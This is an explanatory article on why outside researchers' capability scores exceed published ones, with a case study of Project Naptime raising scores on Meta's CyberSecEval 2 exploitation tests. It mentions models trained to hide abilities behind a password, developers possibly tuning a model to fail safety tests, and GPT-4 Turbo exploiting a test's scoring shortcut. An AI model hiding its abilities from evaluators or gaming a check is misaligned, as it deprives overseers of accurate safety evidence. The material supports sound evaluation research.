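# When outside researchers exceed a developer's capability scores after a model's release

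## What counts as an outside team beating a developer's score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The companies that build large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, publish benchmark scores when they release a new model. Most of these scores advertise the model, but some support the claim that releasing it is safe. For example, a developer might test whether the model can break into computer systems and cite a low score as evidence of safety. After the release, other people can run the model too, and they occasionally get far better results than the published score suggested, as Google's Project Naptime did in 2024 on software-vulnerability tests that Meta had written.

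A higher score from an outside team can mean that the developer's test missed something the model could already do. It can also mean that the outside team used a newer version of the model, gave it ten tries where the developer gave it one, or graded more generously. Telling these cases apart requires some defined terms and a clear idea of what a score measures.

### What a score records

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 coding tasks. In each task, a model receives a real bug report from a Python project and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. The model only writes text, so other software has to show it the files, run its commands, return the output and decide when to stop. Somebody also has to set a spending limit and write the scoring rule. The published percentage depends on all of this, so Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test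 of an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) as a test of the model and the surrounding software together.

The surrounding software alone can change a score substantially. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from a leaderboard run by the company Morph. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, with the benchmark's standard software, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product.

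Scores also depend on how much computation a test allows. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in 2026 that raising the cap on computation changes the capability that a test measures. In a study of GPT-4 agents, METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, allowed 500,000 tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and checked that success rates had levelled off by that point. A test that stops while success rates are still rising gives the same model a lower score.

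*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test whose scores gave no information about the seven models tested. All seven submitted identical output, byte for byte, because the software around them had already made the decisions that mattered. The marking program checked only the form of an answer, so a made-up set of records scored as high as the correct one.

A low score therefore shows only that the model failed in one setup, not that it cannot do the task. In separate testing guidelines, METR (2024) sorted failures by how easily more work would fix them. Some are spurious, such as when a bug cuts off the task instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. Others look real, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept and there is no obvious fix. In between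 are habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as checking every step until the budget runs out. METR offered these categories as informed guesses that it had not tested experimentally. Anthropic advises that when a leading model scores 0% over a hundred attempts at a task, the most likely cause is a flaw in the task. Its example is a task that asks for a script without naming a file path, but is graded by tests that expect the script at one particular path.

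*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capability, holds that a capability claim which leaves out how the testers worked with the model is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Similarly, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR regards its best-known numbers, which estimate the length of the tasks a model can complete, as reasonable lower bounds. A high score is better evidence of capability than a low one, since the model produced the answers, but only if it had not memorised them, found them online or tricked the marking program.

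### The vocabulary

A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Much of the literature calls it a harness. METR's simplest scaffold for GPT-4, for example, consisted of a short prompt and a loop that let the model run Bash and Python commands. Its most elaborate scaffold generated eight possible actions at each step and took the one scored highest by a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings.

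Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, using prompts, tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (a modest amount of further training). For example, a tester might notice that a model submits answers without checking them and add a reminder to check. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that safety testers use elicitation to avoid underestimating what a model can do.

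The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test obtained and the best score obtainable from the same model. In the GPT-4 study, METR's basic scaffold solved 30% of the tasks and its best scaffold solved 38%, so if the difference is real, the basic test left a gap of at least 8 percentage points. The gap could be larger, because a later team may always find a better prompt.

Researchers can test methods for drawing out a model's abilities by building a model whose ceiling they know in advance. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. Prompting and steering (altering the model's internal activity as it runs) both worked on multiple-choice questions, but neither recovered the full ability to write code. So a tester can try standard methods in good faith and still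 miss an ability the model has, although a deliberately hidden skill may behave differently from one that training left undeveloped.

Pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. Under pass@10, a programming problem counts as solved if any of ten programs works. The measure became standard with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the HumanEval set of hand-written programming problems. The researchers generated 200 programs per problem and used the number that worked to estimate how often a batch of k would contain a success. For three sample problems, the chance that a single program from their model worked was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The first problem counts as solved under almost any rule, but whether the other two do depends heavily on k.

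A verifier is a check that shows an agent whether its attempt succeeded. When an agent is looking for a memory bug, a crash of the target program shows that its input worked. The marking program at the end of a test is a verifier only if the agent can see the result and try again. METR looked for strong existing agents to compare with its own, but several required multiple submissions with feedback on each, which METR's tasks did not allow.

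A held-out set consists of test tasks that the people building the scaffold have not seen. For example, a team with 100 tasks might adjust its prompts on 75 and report the score on the other 25. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives a similar rule of thumb. The network is a group of government bodies, including those of the US and UK. The guide calls tuning and reporting on the same tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, because the scaffold may have learned only the quirks of those tasks. METR dropped tasks from its own study for this reason.

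### Whose score is the baseline?

Strictly speaking, an outside team beats a developer's score only when its result exceeds the one the developer published for its own model. Many reports of large gains use a baseline produced by someone other than the developer.

The developer has the best access to a model. It holds the weights (the numbers that training sets, which fix the model's behaviour), can use versions that do not refuse, and can fine-tune freely. Outsiders usually work through a paid service. METR, for example, could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, which offered one kind of training. This advantage, together with a commercial reason to score well, makes a developer hard to beat on coding or mathematics. On tests of dangerous skills the incentive is weaker or may run the other way, since a high score can bring restrictions. METR's guidelines raise the concern that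 a developer might adjust a model to fail a test's particular tasks while keeping the underlying ability. That possibility is a reason for testers to actively elicit a model's abilities, but it is not evidence that any developer has made such an adjustment.

Benchmark authors who score other companies' models want to rank them, so they treat every model alike and tune for none. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents choose the settings of machine-learning experiments, gives every agent the same tasks, budget, number of interventions and scoring rules. Meta was in this position when it ran OpenAI's models on its own vulnerability benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, and published the scores that Project Naptime later exceeded. A big gain over such a baseline shows that the benchmark's setup missed much of the model's capability, but it doesn't show that the model's developer made a mistake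 unless the developer had relied on the low score.

Independent evaluators are separate from both the model's developer and the benchmark's creators. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs many models under consistent, documented settings and labels results it collects from elsewhere. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it found no significant difference between its own scores and those reported by the developers of the leading models it checked. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that evaluators testing agents have to choose between one standard scaffold for all models, which makes the ranking fair, and the strongest product available for each, which comes closer to showing what the model can do. An independent score obtained with a standard scaffold is a poor substitute for the developer's.

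*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and no repeated tries, compared with 62.2% for the best public scaffold known to use that model. Both figures come from outside teams, so the gap of about 29 points is easy to mistake for a gain over Anthropic's own score. The team with the lower score deliberately kept its scaffold simple so that it could compare models.

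### What has to be equal

An outside team's gain can be credited to better elicitation only if the team used the same weights, tasks, scoring and number of attempts as the developer.

A later version released by the developer counts as a new model, even if it is sold under the same name, because its weights are different. In METR's study, the raw GPT-4 that came out of OpenAI's main training solved 5% of the tasks with a basic scaffold. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, solved 30% with the same scaffold. That improvement is three times what METR got from its own scaffolds, and a careless comparison would have credited it to outsiders. METR also left out GPT-4 Turbo, which it thought probably came from a different base model. The 62.2% above needs the same care, because Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, in June and October. An outside team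 may lightly fine-tune the released weights and still claim a gain, since that is elicitation.

The same model weights can behave differently depending on which company hosts them. Epoch AI ran the same open models through several hosts and found that some returned empty or truncated answers. In one case, the reasoning effort setting did not reach OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, so it performed the same at all three levels.

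Scores on the same benchmark may cover different sets of tasks. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with the test infrastructure. If a model solved 334 of the 477, or 70%, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on the missing 23. An outside result of 71% on all 500 would therefore not prove that the outside team had done better.

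The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows prompts and settings to vary with the purpose of a test but wants the same marking criteria in every comparison. Attempts are harder to compare. A scaffold that drafts eight candidate actions at each step but submits one final answer has made one attempt, using more compute. A system that submits eight answers and gets credit if any is right has made eight attempts, so its pass@8 should not be compared with a developer's pass@1. Scaffolds and inference budgets (the tokens, time or money a model may spend on a task) can differ, since they are what the outside team is trying to improve, but readers need to know both teams' budgets to tell whether the gain came from a better method or a larger budget.

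*When Agents Fail* (2026) uses a design that meets all four conditions. Within each benchmark, every supported pairing of model and scaffold attempts the same tasks four times and is graded with the benchmark's original code. Each comparison changes only one component. Few outside teams that report a higher score do all of this.

Even in a fair comparison, a score can rise by chance. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for GPT-OSS on GPQA's 198 questions, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. METR's rise from 30% to 38% was not significant either, since each figure had a margin of error of 6 points either way.

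### Ratios, points and failures removed

The same improvement can look large or small depending on how a team reports it. Suppose one outside team raises a score from 5% to 10%, and another raises a score on a different benchmark from 80% to 90%. The second gain is larger in percentage points, but the first is larger relative to the starting score.

| Way of expressing the gain | 5% to 10% | 80% to 90% |
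|---|---|---|
| Ratio of new score to old | 2.0 | 1.125 |
| Percentage points | 5 | 10 |
| Share of failures removed | about 5% | 50% |

The first team can say it doubled the score, but it cut failures only from 95% to 90%, while the second team halved them. Measured by the share of failures removed, the second team did about ten times better. Ratios make gains that start near zero look large, even though going from 5% to 10% on a benchmark of 20 tasks means solving just one more task. When the starting score is zero, the ratio is undefined. Percentage points understate gains near the top, where a model at 90% has only 10 points left to gain.

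The log-odds of a score p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), the ratio of successes to failures. On this scale, a one-point gain counts for more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. The two invented gains are almost equal, at 0.75 and 0.81, and METR's rise from 30% to 38% is 0.36.

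## What did Project Naptime do to Meta's CyberSecEval 2 scores?

In June 2024, two members of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown software flaws, reported that they had used a system called Naptime to raise scores on Meta's hacking tests by up to 20 times (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). They published results for each model with several numbers of attempts and two versions of the scoring, so readers can work out how much of the gain came from better elicitation and how much from changes to the test.

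### Meta's test

Meta published CyberSecEval 2 in April 2024 alongside its Llama 3 models. Some of the benchmark's tests check whether a model writes insecure code or agrees to help with cyberattacks. Project Zero worked on the tests that check whether a model can exploit a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its author never intended.

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes test programs of about 100 lines each. Software generated most of them at random so that a model could not have memorised the answers, and paired each generated program with a hidden solution to guarantee the task was possible. Naptime attempted two groups of these tests. In the buffer overflow tests, a program copies its input into a space that may be too small, and the model must supply an input that spills over and changes a neighbouring value. Changing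 the value at all earns 0.5, and changing it to the required number earns 1. In the other group, which Project Zero calls advanced memory corruption, the programs contain a wider range of memory bugs, and the model gets 1 for triggering the failure and 0 otherwise.

Meta's prompt contained the program's entire source code and asked for a reply in JSON, a rigid data format, with a single field for the answer. The model could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a mistake. Meta used GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4 because GPT-4 did not support JSON output. Meta ran the models on default settings and averaged the scores of several answers to each task, so its figures estimate how well a model does in one attempt.

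GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 on buffer overflow, where most models scored 0, and 0.16 on advanced memory corruption. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states", though they expected exploitation skills to improve as models got better at coding in general. They said they chose the tests so that solving them reliably would indicate a significant breakthrough.

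Meta wrote the benchmark but did not develop the models whose scores Naptime improved on, so Naptime did not exceed a developer-reported score. Meta did develop some of the other models it tested, including Llama 3, but Project Zero ran only the models from Meta's paper that it knew could use tools well, which were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Project Zero added two of Google's own models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which do not appear in Meta's exploitation results. It also tried Mistral's models but could not get them to work reliably over many steps.

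### How Naptime worked

Project Zero started building Naptime in mid-2023, before CyberSecEval 2 existed, mainly to look for new variants of known bugs. There is therefore less reason to worry that the team tuned its tools to Meta's tasks.

Glazunov and Brand thought the way Meta posed its tasks made them unrealistically difficult. A human researcher makes a guess about a flaw, tests it and revises it, often many times. Glazunov and Brand set out five principles for giving a model the same opportunity. The model should have room to reason at length, because longer explanations had consistently led to more accurate results. It should be able to interact with the program and fix near misses, and it should have specialist tools. The system should check each proposed solution automatically and with certainty. It should also explore different ideas in separate runs, because models proved very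 inefficient at pursuing several in one.

Naptime's four tools put these principles into practice:

- A code browser shows the source of any function and where else the program uses it.
- A Python tool runs short scripts, for calculations and for building precise inputs.
- A debugger runs the program on an input and lets the model inspect its state along the way.
- A reporter lets the model claim success, which triggers an automatic check, or give up.

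Each run could last up to 16 steps. In the post's example challenge, GPT-4 answered Meta's prompt with a single string of repeated letters. With Naptime, it began by looking up the program's main function.

Project Zero introduced the reasoning, tools and feedback together, so its scores cannot show how much each of them contributed.

### Buffer overflow

Glazunov and Brand first ran Meta's own prompt to check that they could reproduce its scores. They then gave that prompt 10 and 20 attempts at each task, counting the best, and did the same for Naptime. These were the main results on the buffer overflow tests:

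| Model | Meta's paper | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 10 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | none | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | none | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

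The claimed 20-fold gain comes from comparing GPT-4 Turbo's score of 1.00 with Naptime to the 0.05 in Meta's paper, but Naptime had at least ten attempts and Meta's prompt had one. With 20 attempts each, the score rises from 0.20 to 1.00, a factor of five. With one attempt each, it rises from 0.02 to 0.71, a factor of about 35. The ratio is unstable because the starting scores are close to zero. The gain is very large either way, at 80 percentage points with 20 attempts and 69 with one.

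The 0.20 score also overstates how well Meta's prompt worked. Every success Project Zero got by repeating the prompt earned only half marks, so GPT-4 Turbo got partial credit on about 40% of the tasks and fully solved none. An input earned the 0.5 if its length fell within a particular four-byte range, and the GPT models landed in that range more often than the Gemini models because their answers varied more. Glazunov and Brand expected scores from repeated attempts with this prompt to level off at around 0.50, whereas Naptime fully solved every task within ten attempts.

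Naptime can use much more inference than Meta's prompt for the same number of attempts. Twenty Naptime runs of up to 16 steps can take as many as 320 rounds of model output, compared with 20 short answers under Meta's prompt. However, if repeating Meta's prompt cannot raise the score much above 0.50, more attempts would not have closed the gap.

### Advanced memory corruption

Project Zero's headline result for this group was a rise from 0.24 to 0.76. The 0.76 is GPT-4 Turbo's score with Naptime and 20 attempts. The 0.24 is evidently another model's score, since Project Zero compared the top scores on each test and GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.16 in Meta's paper. Comparing GPT-4 Turbo with itself therefore makes the gain larger, from 0.16 to 0.76, but each further correction makes it smaller.

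| What the comparison holds equal | Without Naptime | With Naptime | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the headline) | 0.24 | 0.76 | 52 |
| Model (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.16 | 0.76 | 60 |
| Model and crash detector | 0.32 | 0.76 | 44 |
| Model, crash detector and 20 attempts | 0.42 | 0.76 | 34 |
| All of these, with an easy shortcut removed | 0.32 | 0.55 | 23 |

The crash detector is AddressSanitizer, a standard tool that stops a program when it misuses memory. Memory errors do not always crash a program, so Meta's original setup could mark a successful answer as a failure. Project Zero added the detector to make crashes more consistent. With Meta's prompt and a single attempt, this change alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32. The new scoring is arguably more accurate, which makes 0.32 the fairer baseline.

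Allowing 20 attempts raised the score under Meta's prompt again, to 0.42. When Project Zero repeated the original test once, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16, the same as in Meta's paper, so a newer version of the model is unlikely to explain the rest of the gain.

The last correction fixed a flaw in the tests. When Glazunov and Brand reviewed their results, they noticed that some of the generated programs had a much easier solution than Meta had intended. A function for decoding text contained a check that halted the program if it met an unexpected character. The test counted this as a crash, so a model could get full marks without finding the memory bug. The team removed the check and reran all the tests.

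With 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55 with Naptime and from 0.42 to 0.32 with Meta's prompt. GPT-4 Turbo had relied on the shortcut more when it had tools. Gemini 1.5 Pro with Naptime fell only from 0.60 to 0.58, so it now scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo. Project Zero published both sets of results but kept 0.76 as the headline score at the top of its post.

Comparing scores from one attempt and from 20 on the corrected tests shows how much the gain depended on repetition. All scores below use the crash detector.

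| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

With a single attempt, Naptime doubled Gemini 1.5 Flash's score, raised GPT-4 Turbo's slightly and lowered the other two models' slightly. The tables give no margins of error, so the small differences may be due to chance. With 20 attempts, every model scored higher with Naptime. Between ten and 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo's score stayed at 0.32 with Meta's prompt and rose from 0.51 to 0.55 with Naptime.

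The corrected gain for GPT-4 Turbo, from 0.32 to 0.55, removes about a third of the failures, compared with about two thirds for the headline gain, from 0.24 to 0.76. The corrected gain is still substantial on a test where repeating the original prompt had stopped helping.

It may also underestimate what a determined team could have achieved. Project Zero had not searched extensively for the best settings, since a high score on this benchmark was not its main goal. On the original tests, which still had the shortcut, doubling the limit from 16 to 32 steps raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.60 to 0.76 with 20 attempts. Keeping the limit at 16 steps but allowing 40 attempts raised it from 0.60 to 0.68. The team did not report these longer runs on the corrected tests, so some of the extra points may come from the shortcut.

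### The smaller models and one added sentence

Naptime barely raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's buffer overflow score, which was 0.21 with 20 attempts compared with 0.19 under Meta's prompt. The model gained seven points on the corrected memory tests.

One problem was that the tools were too demanding. To solve a task, the model had to request the source code, write working Python to build an input, run the program on it and report the result. Smaller models could not reliably complete all these steps in one run. Simplifying the tools would probably have helped them, but the team wanted a system flexible enough for real software.

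The other explanation was that the prompt did not tell the models they had to exploit a memory bug. Meta's buffer overflow prompt left this out, and Project Zero had kept the omission when it wrote its own. The run records suggested that this was holding the smaller models back. As an experiment, the team added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it so that the program would output a score of 1.0. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72.

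That sentence added 46 points, twice the corrected gain that GPT-4 Turbo got from all of Naptime on the memory tests. GPT-4 Turbo had done very well on buffer overflow without the hint, so it must usually have worked out the goal from the code. For a smaller model, a low score could reflect an unclear instruction more than a lack of skill. The team expected the sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo similarly but did not report trying it. The team also did not report adding the sentence to Meta's original prompt, so its results do not show whether Gemini 1.5 Flash could have used the hint without Naptime's tools.

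### How much Project Zero claimed

Glazunov and Brand wrote that substantial progress was still needed before such tools could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work, and they described the research that models could do as "admittedly rather basic". They did not present their scores as evidence that models had become dangerous.

Their reason was that the tests differ from real work. Every test program contains a bug, and the model can always reach it through command-line input. In large software, much of the work is deciding where to look and understanding what an attacker could control. They likened solving the isolated challenges to targeted fuzzing, in which a researcher feeds one part of a program many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

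Project Zero and Meta broadly agreed about the practical abilities of models in mid-2024. But Project Zero disputed that Meta's scores could support that view, because a test that forbids reasoning and feedback could miss a breakthrough. Project Zero's results also undermine Meta's idea that reliable success on the tests would mark a breakthrough, because its researchers got a perfect buffer overflow score with GPT-4 Turbo and still did not think the model was ready to help them much.

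### How Meta treated the result

Meta published CyberSecEval 3 about a month later, in July 2024. It included the security evaluation of the Llama 3 family. The largest model in the family, Llama 3 405B, came out at the same time. In this case, Meta was using the scores to judge the risks of a model it had developed.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) mentions Naptime twice. In its review of earlier work, it cites Naptime's higher scores as a sign of how important it is to publish benchmarks that others can build on. In its section on software vulnerabilities, it acknowledges that its own test again used a single prompt without examples, while Naptime had improved results with tools and scaffolding. The researchers planned to explore this in future work.

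Wan and colleagues did not rerun the tests with a stronger scaffold before drawing their conclusions. Llama 3 405B scored 22% higher than GPT-4 Turbo on the exploitation tests according to the body of their paper, and 23% higher according to its summary. They called this incremental progress, not a breakthrough. Naptime had already raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests far above the original, so a lead measured with the simple prompt gives little idea of how well Llama 3 405B would have done with good tools.

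They also argued that there was no evidence of AI systems outperforming traditional tools and manual techniques on real programs. One reason they gave was that such work takes many steps of reasoning with feedback from analysis tools, which they considered beyond current models. GPT-4 Turbo had just used a debugger in this way in Naptime, although only on toy programs.

Meta also tested whether Llama 3 models could break into a Windows server on their own. Over 85 runs, the models found open ports and services, but every attempt to exploit a flaw failed, and Meta judged the risk of autonomous attacks to be low. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that the scores might be too low because they had not tried advanced prompting, and malicious users might do better by putting more time into prompts, fine-tuning or an agent framework. They did not estimate how much higher the scores might be, even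 though Project Zero's results offered a starting point for the vulnerability tests.

### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Project Zero then worked with Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, to develop Naptime into a system called Big Sleep. In late 2024, Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Big Sleep had found a previously unknown memory bug in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory bug in widely used real software. It reported the bug in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it appeared in an official release.

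The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.16 on the corrected memory tests with Meta's prompt and original crash detection. Its task was narrower than a general search for bugs. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and dropped the trivial ones. It then gave the agent the description and text of a change and asked it to look for related problems that remained in the current version. This spared the agent some of the work of finding where to look, which Glazunov and Brand had described as a large part of real security research.

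In the successful run, the bug was only loosely related to the change the agent started from. One of the agent's early test inputs failed because SQLite's configuration lacked a component, so it searched the code for a substitute. It described what it was looking for only vaguely until the program crashed, then explained the cause clearly and accurately.

The crash came from an internal check that the team had switched on in the agent's copy of SQLite. A similar check had given models easy false successes in Meta's tests, but the team confirmed that without the check, this bug would corrupt memory and was probably exploitable.

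The team found that the standard fuzzing setups for SQLite had missed the bug because they either left out the relevant component or contained an older version of the code. When the team ran its own fuzzer on the same program it had given the agent, the fuzzer did not find the bug in 150 hours of processor time. Google Project Zero acknowledged that this fuzzer was poorly suited to database queries, and thought one built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities. The post reports one success, which shows that Gemini 1.5 Pro could find a real bug with the right help, but it gives no success rate.

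Later systems have gone much further, finding flaws in widely used software. In July 2025, Google Cloud reported that Big Sleep had helped identify a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and were about to use. Google also announced the first 20 vulnerabilities Big Sleep had reported, including some in the image editor ImageMagick and the video library FFmpeg, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that by August 2026, agents at Google's security firm Mandiant had found over 100 serious flaws in two days, although a human consultant had to reproduce each one before it counted.

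Attackers have benefited too. They exploited one flaw, found by an AI research agent, within four days of its disclosure, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) describes what Google considers the first observed case of an AI system finding and exploiting vulnerabilities without human intervention. These developments do not show how far Meta's original scores were too low, because they involved newer models as well as better scaffolds, and Meta's 2024 conclusion applied only to the models of its time.

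## Where do the extra points come from?

Naptime gave its models several kinds of help at once. Other researchers have varied them one at a time, and their results explain how each kind works and why the same help can add more than ten points on one benchmark and almost nothing on another.

### Reasoning and tools

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A model that writes out its working can therefore build on intermediate results, which it lacks when the prompt demands an immediate answer. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on school maths problems, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion weights that worked step by step beat a version with 540 billion weights that answered directly. Working step by step took up to ten times as much text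 per answer. Developers now train models to reason before answering, so outsiders have less to gain from this technique than they did in 2023.

Tools handle tasks that the model does unreliably. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, learned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, on tests of maths, facts and dates. It barely improved at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

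Tools help most when the model can use one result to choose its next action. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to look up the film, read the director's name and then search for that person. An agent limited to one search per attempt cannot do this, however many attempts it gets.

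Giving an agent more rounds of interaction can raise its score. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string of text. Raising the limit from 10 rounds to 30 improved its scores on three sets of puzzles, but each increase added less. One reason is that an agent sometimes gets stuck and keeps repeating the same command.

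### Refusals, early stopping and clumsy software

Some extra points come from removing failures that have little to do with ability, such as refusals, which can hide almost everything a model can do. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models three times on each of the 39 challenges in Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs before using any tools and scored 0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, while the older GPT-5.5, which rarely refused, scored 94.1%.

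All 106 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were refusals, so it solved the puzzle in all 11 runs that it did not refuse. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra solved 77 of the 78 that it did not refuse. The models may have tended to refuse harder puzzles, so these ratios do not show how they would have done on the rest. But an outside team with a version that did not refuse could report a huge gain without improving the model's skills. The test also ended each run at the first refusal, whereas a determined user could rephrase the request.

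Agents also lose points by stopping early. Wei and colleagues removed a tool for giving up from the scaffold they started with, to make the agent persist. METR, formerly ARC Evals, adapted a widely used open-source agent design called ReAct to compare it with its own. The ReAct agent did very poorly until METR made it shorten long outputs and cut off commands that ran too long. Even then, ReAct and another open-source agent, AutoGPT, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model. METR concluded that small differences in prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident.

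### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task in one attempt, and its attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The chance that at least one succeeds (pass@10) is therefore about 65%, and with 20 attempts it is 88%. Allowing more attempts raises the reported score from 10% to 65% or more without any change to the model.

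Testers do not know p, so they run the model n times and count the successes, c. Putting c/n into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. The standard method instead calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success, which is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n runs. For a model that succeeded in 2 of 12 runs, this method gives a pass@5 of 68%, while the simple formula gives 60%.

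The formula applies to a single task. It gives the wrong result when applied to a benchmark's average score if tasks differ in difficulty, as these three invented benchmarks show. Each has an average pass@1 of 10%.

| Chance of success in one attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every task | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 0.19 on half the tasks, 0.01 on the other half | 10% | 49% | 82% |
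| 1 on a tenth of the tasks, 0 on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Repeated attempts help most when the model has a modest chance on every task. They do nothing for tasks that it always solves or never solves. The three sample problems in the HumanEval paper have success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%, which average 36%. A model with a 36% chance on every problem would have a 99% chance of solving each one at least once in ten attempts (pass@10). Calculating pass@10 for each problem separately and then averaging gives only 63%.

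Real benchmarks have the same unevenness. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied open models that had attempted 128 maths problems many times. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate over all problems fell far more slowly, because a small fraction of problems had tiny success rates and stayed unsolved after many attempts. Two models with the same pass@1 can therefore have very different pass@100 scores, and testers can foresee this only from the success rates on individual tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues built a forecasting method on those rates. On artificial data, its estimates of how fast scores would rise had about a tenth of the error of the usual method.

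### Why someone has to check the answers

Repeated attempts help a user only if there is a way to tell which one is right. Hacking often meets this condition, since an attacker who decrypts a file can read it and one who breaks into a database can see the data. Wei and colleagues also require that the attacker can start afresh after a failure. Someone analysing a program on their own computer can reset it each time, but a website may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. In such cases they allow only one attempt (k = 1).

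Repeated runs can raise scores most on tasks where users have no reliable way to pick the best answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with ten short runs that used the same total number of tokens. On HealthBench, which marks medical advice against criteria written by doctors, the average score rose from 0.50 with one run to 0.78 when the best of ten counted. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, it rose from 0.42 to 0.61. On two coding benchmarks and one in mathematics, the gains were between 3 and 6 points. But a patient has no marking program to pick the best of ten pieces of medical advice, so most of the HealthBench gain would be unavailable in practice.

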